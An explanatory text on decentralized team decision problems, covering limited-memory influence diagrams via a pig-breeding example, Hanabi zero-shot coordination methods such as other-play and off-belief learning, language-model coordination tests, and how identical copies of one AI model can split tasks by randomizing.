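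The search has the same weakness as JESP, and here it can affect a single agent. When Sinha and colleagues used plain alternating best replies, the agents earned −200, the same as if they had listened 100 times. The method changes one agent's rule at one step at a time. If neither agent ever uses its memory, storing a sound brings no benefit because no later rule uses it. Changing a later rule doesn't help either, because the agent has no stored sound to use, and opening a door alone after a single sound is worth −7.5, compared with −2 for listening. The agent would have to change what it stores and how it later uses it at the same time, just as two team members may have to change their rules together.

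To escape such plans, Sinha and colleagues first make the agents risk-seeking, so that rare but high rewards count for more. They illustrate this with a game in which two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if they choose differently. Suppose each starts by choosing A with a probability of 90%. The average reward for either agent is then 0.8 for A and −8.4 for B, so both settle on A. If each reward r instead counts as eʳ, the averages are 6.7 for A and 40.3 for B, so both move to B. The method gradually reduces this preference for risk until the agents are maximizing the ordinary expected reward. It also moves each policy only part of the way towards the best reply at each turn, so the search rules out fewer options. In the tiger problem, the search needed both changes to reach 120.3.

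The same experiments show that memory isn't necessarily important in a problem with many states. In a problem with two Mars rovers and 256 states, agents with no stored memory earned 252.6 over 100 steps, and agents with three memory values earned 253.9. In the tiger problem, which has two states, agents that could use only the latest sound they heard lost 123.

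## A pig breeder who keeps no records

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduces the limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID) with the example of a pig breeder who writes nothing down and cannot tell one animal's past from another's. Unlike the agents in the last experiments, which could store one of a few values from step to step, the breeder stores nothing.

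The breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner as a breeding animal, and a pig with a certain disease goes to slaughter for 300. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. One pig in ten is ill in the first month, and the disease then develops as follows.

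| | Chance of being ill next month, without injection | Chance of being ill next month, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy pig | 20% | 10% |
| Ill pig | 90% | 50% |

In one version of the story, the breeder has a full record of every pig's tests and injections. In the other, the breeder knows only each pig's age and this month's test result.

### One breeder or three

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for parts of the payoff. In the pig diagram, arrows run from each month's health to that month's test and the next month's health, and from each injection decision to its cost and the next month's health. An arrow into a decision means the breeder knows the value at the arrow's other end when deciding.

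Traditional influence diagrams assume no forgetting, so whatever the breeder knew in month one is still known in month three, and some authors omit the arrows that would show this. A LIMID must include an arrow for everything the breeder knows when making a decision. With full records, the month-three decision has five incoming arrows, from three tests and two earlier injections, but without records it has only one, from the latest test.

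The two diagrams differ by six arrows. Without those arrows, the breeder's diagram is the same as that of a team of three farmhands who each make one month's decision and never speak to each other. The team members share a payoff, the sale price minus the cost of the injections, but each sees only one test. The information structure is nonclassical because an injection in month one affects the pig's health, and therefore the test in month two, but whoever decides in month two doesn't know the result of the first test.

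Dropping the records also makes the problem smaller, because at each visit the breeder needs a rule only for the two possible results of that visit's test. With records, the breeder needs a rule for every sequence of results so far, which means eight sequences in month three and 65,536 at a sixteenth visit.

### Improving one month at a time

Without records, the breeder can choose among four fixed rules each month: never inject, always inject, inject after a positive test, or inject after a negative one. Over three months this gives 64 strategies, few enough to check them all. Lauritzen and Nilsson also solve the problem by single policy updating, the turn-taking method of the earlier sections, which also works for larger diagrams. With fixed rules, the method must stop after finitely many rounds, because there are finitely many strategies and each round before the last raises the expected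 value.

They start with a breeder who tosses a coin every month, and update the last month first.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Expected value (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin toss | coin toss | coin toss | 644 |
| After updating month 3 | coin toss | coin toss | inject if positive | 667 |
| After updating month 2 | coin toss | inject if positive | inject if positive | 690 |
| After updating month 1 | never | inject if positive | inject if positive | 727 |

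If the breeder decides at random whether to inject in the first two months, 26% of pigs are ill in month three. A pig that then tests positive has a 74% chance of being ill, and an injection lowers its chance of being ill at the sale by 32 percentage points. A healthy pig sells for 700 kroner more than an ill one, so the injection is worth 225 kroner. For a pig that tests negative, the injection is worth 85 kroner, which is less than it costs.

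In month two, an injection after a positive test is worth 104 kroner, so it barely pays. In month one it is worth only 49 kroner, although nearly half the pigs that test positive are ill. An early cure has less effect on the sale price because a healthy pig may fall ill later, and an ill one will probably get an injection later anyway. The month-one rule is therefore never to inject. A second round changes none of the rules, and a check of the fixed strategies confirms that a breeder without records can earn at most 727 kroner.

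The obvious strategies do worse. Always injecting earns 586, never injecting 669, and injecting after every positive test 718.

### What the records are worth

With full records, the breeder can earn 729 kroner per pig, so the records are worth about 2 kroner. The breeder again never injects in month one. In month two, the breeder injects only if both tests were positive. In month three, the breeder injects if either the second or the third test was positive. An injection in the last month pays whenever the probability of illness exceeds 14%. The second test still matters then, because a pig that tested negative, positive and negative, and was never injected, is ill with probability 32%.

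Lauritzen and Nilsson word the month-three rule differently, and their version would leave that pig untreated. With their wording, the strategy earns only 726, less than the best strategy without records. The wording is therefore probably a mistake, but the figure of 729 is correct.

When a diagram is too large to check every strategy, they suggest adding arrows to the forgetful diagram until it becomes easy to solve. The value of the enlarged diagram is an upper limit, since extra information cannot lower what the best strategy earns. In the pig example, they let the breeder know the previous month's test, injection and true state of health. No real breeder could know the last of these, but knowing it makes everything earlier irrelevant, so the problem can be solved in easy steps. The enlarged diagram is worth 732 kroner, so the breeder would know, without checking any other strategy, that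 a strategy earning 727 is at most 5 kroner short of the best.

Knowing the pig's age is worth more than the records. A breeder who didn't know it would need one rule for all three visits, and the best of the four fixed rules, injecting after every positive test, earns 718 instead of 727. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has lost an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, while an absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already made the decision. The breeder in the example knows the pig's age and so is only forgetful.

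The standard example of absent-mindedness is a driver who passes two motorway exits that he cannot tell apart. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second 4 and missing both 1. The driver must use the same rule at both exits. Never leaving earns 1, always leaving earns 0, and leaving with probability one third at each exit earns 1.33 on average. The pig breeder gains nothing by randomizing, because each month has its own rule and, given the rules for the other months, some rule without randomness does at least as well as any other. Fox and colleagues say that earlier work on influence diagrams did not model absent-mindedness. They draw the shared rule as an extra node with an arrow to each decision that uses it.

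### Where the method gets stuck

The pig example is easy for single policy updating. Whatever the breeder does in the first two months, at most 39% of pigs are ill in month three, and injecting only after a positive test is the best month-three rule when between 2% and 43% of pigs are ill. Given that rule, never injecting is best in month one, whatever the breeder does in month two. This leaves only the month-two rule to settle, so there is a single local maximum, and the method finds it from any starting strategy.

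The A and B table from the first section has two local maxima, "both A" with a payoff of 2 and "both B" with a payoff of 1. Choices that don't match have a payoff of 0. As a LIMID, the table has two decision nodes with no arrow between them, both pointing to one payoff node. Single policy updating changes one policy at a time, so if it starts at "both B", it stays there.

Lauritzen and Nilsson advise starting from a random strategy, which helps here. With a partner who chooses by coin toss, A earns 1 on average and B earns 0.5, so the first member to update chooses A and the other then does the same.

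A random start does not guarantee the best result, however. Suppose the payoff is −2 instead of 0 when member 1 chooses A and member 2 chooses B. If member 1 updates first, A earns 0 on average and B earns 0.5, so both end up choosing B. If member 2 updates first, both end up choosing A. The payoff then depends on the order of the updates, and the diagram does not indicate which order is better.

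Detwarasiti and Shachter extend the test from single decisions to sets of decisions. Their method, Strategy Improvement, looks for a set of rules that the team could improve by changing them together. In the A and B table, testing both decisions at once compares all four combinations and finds "both A". The test takes much more computation as the sets grow. The pig example has four rules for one month, sixteen pairs of rules for two months and 64 combinations for all three. Testing all three months together is a full search.

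### The same problem under two names

The terms of the two fields correspond closely.

| Team theory | LIMID | In the pig example |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Decision node | The breeder in month two |
| Member's observation | Arrows into the decision node | That month's test |
| State of the world | Chance nodes, apart from the effects of decisions | Luck in falling ill, recovering and testing |
| Common payoff | Sum of the value nodes | Sale price minus injections |
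| Policy | Policy | Inject if the test is positive |
| Joint policy | Strategy | One rule for each of the three months |
| Team optimum | Global maximum strategy | The strategy worth 727 |
| Person-by-person optimum | Local maximum strategy | The same strategy |
| Alternating best replies, as in JESP | Single policy updating | The steps from 644 to 727 |
| Classical information | No forgetting | The breeder with full records |

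An arrow may be missing from a diagram even when the decision maker has the information. Zhang's 1994 thesis, *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, uses similar diagrams, but its arrows into a decision mean both that the information is available and that the decision may depend on it. An analyst can leave out an arrow because the information is irrelevant, or to keep the calculation manageable. Zhang cites a model of diagnosing acute abdominal pain in which the tenth decision would depend on 69 earlier variables. If each variable has two values, the rule for that decision must cover 2⁶⁹ cases, or 8,192 if the decision depends only on the current and previous periods. The simplified problem is mathematically a team problem with forgetful doctors, even though the doctor in the model has forgotten nothing.

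### When a local maximum is the best strategy

Radner's theorem and its LIMID counterpart both give conditions under which improving one member at a time is enough. Radner's condition concerns the shape of a static team's payoff, regardless of who knows what. Lauritzen and Nilsson's condition, solubility, depends only on the diagram's arrows, so the probabilities and payoffs can be anything.

For a diagram to be soluble, at least one decision must have a best rule that, judging by the arrows alone, doesn't depend on the other rules. The method settles that rule first, then treats the decision as a chance event. If this produces another such decision, the method repeats the step, and continues until none are left. Diagrams with no forgetting are always soluble, because the last decision-maker knows everything the earlier ones knew and did.

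The forgetful pig diagram is not soluble. If more than 43% of pigs were ill in month three, injecting would pay even after a negative test, and the share of ill pigs depends on the earlier rules. The share never exceeds 43% with the numbers in this example, but solubility depends only on the diagram's arrows.

Neither condition implies the other. The two managers with separate demand forecasts satisfy Radner's condition, but their diagram is not soluble because each manager's best order depends on how the other responds. The breeder with full records has a soluble diagram but chooses between injecting and not injecting, so Radner's theorem, which assumes continuous actions, doesn't apply.

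Solubility also guarantees less than Radner's theorem does, because a soluble diagram may still have poor local maxima. In the garage version of the A and B table, suppose the evening driver has a ticket showing the level. The diagram is soluble, since the evening driver's best rule is to look on the level shown, however the morning driver chose it. But if the morning driver always parks on B and the evening driver always looks on B, whatever the ticket shows, neither gains by changing alone. The evening driver would still look on B if the morning driver switched to A, and following the ticket would also send the evening driver to B, because that is the only level it ever shows.

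Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this by starting from a strategy that gives every action some probability and settling the decisions in the right order. The evening driver sees both kinds of ticket and learns to follow them, and then the morning driver parks on A. Lauritzen and Nilsson also point out that two results in the earlier article they build on are inaccurate, because a fixed starting strategy can leave such a bad rule in place.

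Without solubility, finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when the graph is close to a tree and each variable has a bounded number of values, as Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) show in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*. If the variables can have any number of values, the problem does not even admit a provably good approximation.

### Does the LIMID descend from team theory?

Lauritzen and Nilsson give two reasons for dropping the no-forgetting assumption. One is that several cooperating decision-makers may act in parallel or pass on only part of what has happened. The other is limited memory, which Witsenhausen had listed in 1968 as a source of nonclassical information. Lauritzen and Nilsson may have taken the idea from team theory.

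Their references don't support this. They cite twenty works on influence diagrams, probabilistic networks and Markov decision processes, but neither Marschak and Radner nor Witsenhausen. They compare single policy updating with policy iteration, Ronald Howard's 1960 method for Markov decision processes, rather than with the person-by-person methods of team theory. In the acknowledgements, they thank Erik Jørgensen for initiating the research and adapting the pig example. A Danish network for informatics in agriculture funded the work.

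The nearest earlier model they name comes from *A computational theory of decision networks* (Zhang, Qi and Poole, 1994) and already allows several cooperating agents. Zhang's thesis of the same title gives the example of an oil company. Headquarters decides whether to test and drill, then the oil department sets a policy for selling oil and the gas department sets one for selling gas. Neither department has to decide before the other, and they needn't share what they know. This is a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, but none of the 93 items in the thesis's bibliography is on team theory.

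Zhang describes influence diagrams and Markov decision processes as the two "mother theories" of the work. The thesis credits Howard and Matheson, who introduced influence diagrams, with hinting that several decision-makers might break the no-forgetting rule, and J. Q. Smith with noting that a decision-maker might choose or be forced to forget. According to Zhang, nobody had yet studied networks that break the rule, probably because the existing methods for solving influence diagrams depended on it. That may well be true of decision networks, but control theorists had been studying the same kind of problem for 25 years.

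The references and the authors' own accounts all point to decision analysis as the source of their work, and a claim that it descends from team theory would need some positive evidence. The authors may still have known of team theory without citing it, or it may have reached them indirectly, for instance through whatever prompted Howard and Matheson's remark.

Detwarasiti and Shachter's 2005 paper is the first of these works to combine the two traditions. It treats a team as one rational individual with imperfect recall, and it cites Marschak and Radner's book alongside the work of Lauritzen and Nilsson and that of Zhang, Qi and Poole. Later authors could take the connection for granted. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) gives team decision analysis as an additional justification for LIMIDs, because in a team some of the no-forgetting arrows are missing from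 the start.

Team theory is therefore a precursor of the LIMID in that team theorists posed the same kind of problem decades earlier and found some of the same difficulties. On this evidence, though, the similarity is better explained by two groups of researchers dropping the same assumption for their own reasons than by the LIMID having developed from team theory.

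## Hanabi and partners who were not trained together

In the earlier sections, team members chose a joint policy before anyone observed anything. Partners who meet for the first time can't do this. Each arrives with a policy that suits some other partner, and the two policies may not work together. Researchers study this problem mainly with Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The team scores one point for each card on the piles, so the maximum score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own.

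On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one rank and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand. This uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card that fits no pile, the team loses one of its three lives. In most research on unfamiliar partners, a team that loses all three scores zero, but in some studies it keeps its points, which raises the reported averages.

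Hanabi has a nonclassical information structure because a hint changes what the partner knows, and the partner can't see the cards that prompted it. Players therefore have a reason to signal.

### What one hint can mean

Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and the other piles are empty. Alice sees that Bob's only red card is a 3, which he could play now, and gives the hint "red". Eight red cards are not yet on the table: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. If Alice holds no red cards and nobody has discarded one, then from Bob's point of view his card has a 25% chance of being a 3. Alice could make him certain by also hinting "3", but that takes a second token and a second turn.

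If Alice and Bob have agreed that a hint pointing out a single card means "play it", one hint is enough to get Bob to play the card. Under another convention, the same hint means "keep this card", which is useful for the red 5 because the deck has only one. If Alice gives the hint to protect the red 5 and Bob plays it, the team loses a life and can never complete the red pile.

Under a convention, a hint can also mean something unrelated to its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

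### How training produces conventions

In self-play, a learning algorithm controls both players and adjusts their policies over many games to raise the score. Both start by acting nearly at random. If Alice happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when Bob's leftmost card is playable, Bob gains by playing that card after "blue". His response makes the hint more useful to Alice, so she gives it more often in that situation.

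In another training run, the same thing may happen with "red". Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways of rearranging them. A convention based on colours can therefore have many equally good versions. Each version is a person-by-person optimum, so self-play can settle on any of them.

Some methods use the common information for this, as the coordinator does with the controllers' shared record. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates a public belief about the hidden cards. The method counts the remaining cards, rules out those that contradict the hints, and adjusts for the same card not being in two places. In the example, this gives Bob's red card a one in four chance of being a 3. If Alice held the other red 3, Bob would put the chance at one in seven, but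 the public belief would stay at one in four because Alice can't see her own card.

The method also accounts for why a player would choose an action. If the policy is to point out single cards only when they are playable, a hint raises the public belief that the card is playable from 25% to 100%. Both players can make this calculation only if they know the same policy. Partners from separate training runs can form two different "public" beliefs from the same hint.

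### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers measure the problem through cross-play, in which players from two separate training runs play together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve pairs of agents with the leading method of the time, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. They tested every combination over 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the others. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

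In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues show how much the result depends on the training settings. They trained agents with a standard algorithm, varying the size of a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random during training. For each bonus size, they did four runs, or five for the five-player game, changing only the random seed. After training, the agents always take their policy's most probable action.

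| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Self-play scores barely predict the failures in the third column. With the larger bonus, the agents score only slightly lower in self-play and cooperate well with agents from other training runs. A different network design also raises the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

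Forkel and colleagues loosely explain the effect by saying that the bonus makes the objective more concave, which plays a role similar to strict convexity in Radner's theorem. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealized form of the training always leads to the same joint policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable labels alike. The policy may still be poor, because a player who can't rely on the partner to act sensibly may avoid a good plan that depends on the partner.

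### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, starts from the fact that strangers can't coordinate on an arbitrary choice between interchangeable options. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth, the only lever they can tell apart from the rest.

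Other-play looks for this kind of policy by averaging over the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. It maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random. In Hanabi, training proceeds as follows.

1. Before each game, the algorithm draws a separate rearrangement of the colours for each player.
2. Each player sees the cards and hints in their own colours. Alice's red card might be green to Bob, and her hint "red" then reaches him as "green".
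3. Both players learn from the common score.

A rule that "blue" means "play the leftmost card" now fails, because the colour Alice calls blue is usually a different colour for Bob. The hint's literal meaning still works, because the hint and the cards change colour together.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Combining it with an extra training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable, raised the score to 22.07. The self-play scores hardly changed.

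Other-play gives up any gain that depends on breaking a tie between interchangeable options, such as the extra 0.1 from the levers with a reward of 1. It also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are rearranged. The designers must also know the game's symmetries beforehand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents learn them instead. Its Hanabi agents used 11 learned symmetries in place of the 120 exact ones. Forkel and colleagues point out that such learned symmetries are approximate and may be incomplete.

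### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) changes how agents interpret each other's actions. A game simpler than Hanabi can show how the method works. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, behind a wall that hides it from Bob. She can turn on a light that Bob can see, leave the light off, remove the wall, which lowers the payoff by 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob can then guess the animal, for a payoff of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use these payoffs in their tests in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

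Alice and Bob score the full 10 if they share a convention, either that "on" means cat or that "on" means dog. If they use different conventions, they lose 10. Removing the wall always scores 5, while each convention averages 0 across relabellings, so other-play selects removing the wall.

Off-belief learning reaches the same choice by another route.

1. The designers fix a reference policy, for example one that chooses every action at random.
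2. Bob interprets the light as if Alice had followed the reference policy. A random light is no evidence about the animal, so a guess is worth 0 on average and Bob declines for 0.5.
3. Alice expects Bob to respond this way. The light is therefore worth 0.5 to her, ending the game 1, and removing the wall 5.
4. Alice removes the wall, and Bob guesses correctly because he can see the animal.

Bob's belief depends on the reference policy, not on what Alice is currently learning, so the reinforcement that creates a convention in self-play can't begin. Separate runs should reach the same policy, apart from ties and training errors.

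In the Hanabi example, Bob takes the hint "red" literally and estimates a 25% chance that his card is playable. The designers can then repeat the procedure with the finished policy as the new reference. A player following that policy gives hints that are useful when taken literally, so Bob can now infer something from a hint about which cards are useful. Conventions can develop this way, but they develop from the literal meaning of hints rather than by chance. After six rounds of this procedure, Forkel and colleagues' version scored 24.35 in two-player self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

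The method rules out the more efficient codes that two partners could have agreed on, which would earn 10 instead of 5 in the cat and dog game. Agents that follow a purely literal policy also often run low on hints in Hanabi. The agents can't use a convention that arises during play. Even if the light has matched the animal in the same way for five rounds, an agent that treats every signal as random will ignore it in the sixth.

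### People as partners

Cross-play is an easier substitute for tests with people. Hu and colleagues also ran one test with people, in which 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, keeping their points when they ran out of lives. On the same decks, the other-play agent did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice.

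This supports the cross-play ranking, but 15.75 is far below the scores the agents achieved with one another. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test such rankings directly with people, and describes a planned test with 100 participants in a different game.

### Language models

Language models can play Hanabi without training on it, because they can read the rules. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in games with two to five players, with ten games for each number of players. When the prompt listed what each card could still be, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Grok 3 Mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

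For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues give scores of about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. They cite the specialized agent from *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) as scoring at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. The language models kept their points after losing all three lives, so their shortfall would be larger under the stricter scoring.

The way researchers present the game also affects the results. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported 6 points for DeepSeek R1 with two players, whereas Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. The four best models scored about 1.2 to 3.7 points lower when they had to keep track of the possible cards themselves. Some of their errors therefore come from failing to track the cards and would occur with any partner.

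In games where the models tracked the cards themselves, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players scored in between, so mixing the models did not cause the collapse in scores seen when separately trained agents played together. This is only one pairing of models, but it suggests that the models did not rely much on private codes.

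Hayler and colleagues still found failures after removing most of the bookkeeping. In one cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each described its choice as usual or natural. Newer models did not reliably avoid the problem. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%.

They then gave the models a short set of shared principles for avoiding any signal that could be replaced with an equivalent one. With these principles, all 16 combinations of four models in the two roles earned exactly 5 in every game. But in a ten-round version, where partners can build up a convention as they play, the principles lowered the average score of two copies of GPT-5.2 from 82.7 to 50, the amount available from revealing the answer every time.

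The principles did not help in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. There, a common failure involved the Good Touch Principle, a convention that players will eventually play every card a hint points out. The player receiving the hint assumed that it applied, while the player giving the hint did not.

### Could a convention be published in advance?

Since conventions are arbitrary, the designers could publish one, just as a country decides which side of the road to drive on. If everybody adopts it, the joint policy is again common knowledge and the original assumption of team theory holds. In the cat and dog game, publishing "on means cat" would raise the payoff from 5 to 10, so other-play and off-belief learning would be needlessly cautious.

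The Good Touch failure shows that partners can disagree about whether a convention is in force even when it has a name and a clear meaning. Suppose Alice follows the published rule for the light, while Bob follows it with probability q and otherwise reads the light the opposite way. The light is then worth 20q − 10 on average, which beats removing the wall only if q is above 75%. If Bob instead declines to guess when he doesn't know the rule, 47% is enough. The value of publishing a convention depends on how many partners adopt it and on what the rest do.

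Even a rule that seems obvious can be applied in two ways. Hayler and colleagues also had models write complete programs for these games. In a game with cards 1 and 2 and signals A and C, most programs matched them in order, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. Programs by different models averaged −0.51 in the cat and dog game, where some put "on" before "off" and matched it with cat, while others treated "off" as 0 and matched that with cat.

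Partners who can exchange a message before they play could name the convention they use, if they both understand the message. An agent could also watch its partners play and try to work out their conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposes showing an agent ten games between its future teammates before it joins them.

Hu and colleagues ask designers to agree on much less. They suppose that separate firms are building agents for situations nobody has specified yet, so the firms can't publish a policy for each situation and can only agree on a learning rule, such as other-play. The learning rule is also a published convention, but a single agreement covers many games.

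The firms might still implement the rule differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), using 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for such agreements, but one research group wrote all the implementations, and independent firms might differ in ways it did not try. The group also discarded another 11 implementations that played badly even with their own training partners.

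## Parallel instances of one AI model

The Hanabi agents in the last section played badly with unfamiliar partners because each had learned its policy in a separate training run. Copies of one AI model share a policy because they have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any input. A developer can run many copies at once. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context, the text it has received and produced so far. If the instances have the same goal but share no context, they are a team whose members all apply the same policy to different observations.

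The common rule is also a disadvantage when the team needs two instances with the same input to do different things, because both must follow it.

### Ten copies and ten tasks

Suppose ten copies of a model each choose one of ten tasks. They receive identical prompts, cannot communicate and choose at the same time. The team's payoff is the number of tasks that at least one copy chooses.

Under a deterministic rule, such as "take the first task on the list", all ten copies choose the same task and the payoff is 1. If each copy chooses at random with equal probabilities, all ten miss a given task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The copies then cover 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) tasks on average, or about 6.5. No other probabilities do better, because the more likely the copies are to choose a task, the less a further increase adds to the chance that it is covered. If the prompts also number the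 copies from 1 to 10, the rule "take the task with your number" covers all ten tasks.

| What the copies do | Tasks covered on average |
|---|---|
| All follow the same deterministic rule | 1 |
| Each takes task 1 with probability 90%, otherwise one of the other nine at random | 1.95 |
| Each chooses at random among all ten | 6.5 |
| Five choose at random among tasks 1 to 5, five among tasks 6 to 10 | 6.7 |
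| Each pair of copies has two tasks, and each copy tosses a coin | 7.5 |
| Each takes the task with its own number | 10 |

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies with the same prompt can give different answers. But a model that strongly favours one answer is close to the case in the second row of the table. The copies' random choices must also be independent. If all ten copies run with the same random seed, they make the same choice and cover only one task.

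### Why randomizing helps copies

In an ordinary team, the members can follow different rules, and randomizing never raises the best achievable payoff. The team can go through its members one at a time and replace each random choice with a definite one without lowering the expected payoff, as with the pig breeder's separate rules for each month. For example, ten members who start by choosing tasks at random would end up with one task each.

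Copies of one model share the same rule, so it can't be changed for one copy without changing it for all of them. Suppose there are two copies and two tasks, and each copy independently takes task A with probability p and task B otherwise. On average they cover 1 + 2p(1 − p) tasks. This average is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and rises to 1.5 when each copy tosses a fair coin, because the two tosses can come out differently.

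The absent-minded driver from the section on the pig breeder randomizes for the same reason. Ten identical copies are like one worker who chooses a task ten times without knowing how many times they have already chosen. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends content on many people's phones and can contact its developer only once a day. The developer wants to find out what people like, but under a deterministic rule every user would see the same content and the developer would learn very little.

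Once the copies are numbered, one rule can assign a different action to each number, so in effect each copy has its own rule. The copies are then an ordinary team and no longer need to randomize, even though the numbers carry no information about the tasks.

However, someone has to coordinate the numbers. If each copy knows only its own serial number and the last digits are random, choosing tasks by last digit still covers only 6.5 tasks on average. If every copy can see all ten serial numbers, each can take the task that matches its place in the order.

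A coin toss that all the copies can see doesn't help with the ten tasks, since unnumbered copies would all respond to it in the same way, but it can help against an opponent. In an example from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), one team member has to tell another whether a bit is 0 or 1 while an opponent tries to guess it. If the teammates first toss a coin together to decide whether the message will be true or reversed, the team's value rises from −1/2 to 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes such joint coins from its model of a forgetful agent, because an agent that could coordinate its choices this way would have a form of memory.

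### What training a shared rule can guarantee

Training usually improves a shared rule in small steps, so it may end at a local optimum, a shared rule that no small change improves. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if the members are interchangeable, such a rule is also a person-by-person optimum. This means that no member can raise the common payoff by changing its own rule alone, however large the change.

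To see why, suppose one of ten copies could improve the result by switching to some action. Let each copy switch with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that exactly one switches is about 1%, and the chance that two or more switch is only about 0.004%. If the probability is small enough, the expected gain from a single switch outweighs the expected harm from several copies switching at once. A small change to the shared rule would then improve the expected payoff, so the rule was not a local optimum.

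In the task example, a copy that always takes task 1 while the other nine choose at random leaves the average at 6.51. If a second copy then always takes task 2, the average rises to 6.56. Emmons and colleagues show that this pattern, in which changing one copy gains nothing but changing two in different ways helps, is typical. Apart from degenerate cases, small changes that differ between team members can always improve a randomized local optimum but can't improve a deterministic one. A developer who trains a shared policy to a randomized optimum and then retrains only one copy will therefore see no improvement.

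In a search for the best shared rules in randomly generated games with two to five players, the best rule found was randomized in 36% to 60% of the games, so members could improve on it by specializing. This never happened in games that always reward matching choices.

Randomizing isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If the robots have no numbers to tell them apart, and each chooses b with probability 10% and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time. Their best shared rule is therefore to always choose a.

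The theorem doesn't guarantee a good rule. In the A and B table from the first section, where both choosing A gives a payoff of 2 and both choosing B gives 1, "both B" is a local optimum among shared rules. If both members start by choosing A with a probability below one third, small improvements to their shared rule lead them to B. The theorem also requires a common payoff. If the members' payoffs differ slightly, a member may gain by changing its rule alone, but the gain is at most proportional to the difference.

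### How hard it is to find the best rule

A single agent with perfect recall can find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, a diagram of every way events can unfold. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any strategy can reach a given payoff. This is true even if every decision looks the same to the agent and the game never lasts more than three moves. Under a standard assumption, there is also no fast algorithm that can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff in all cases.

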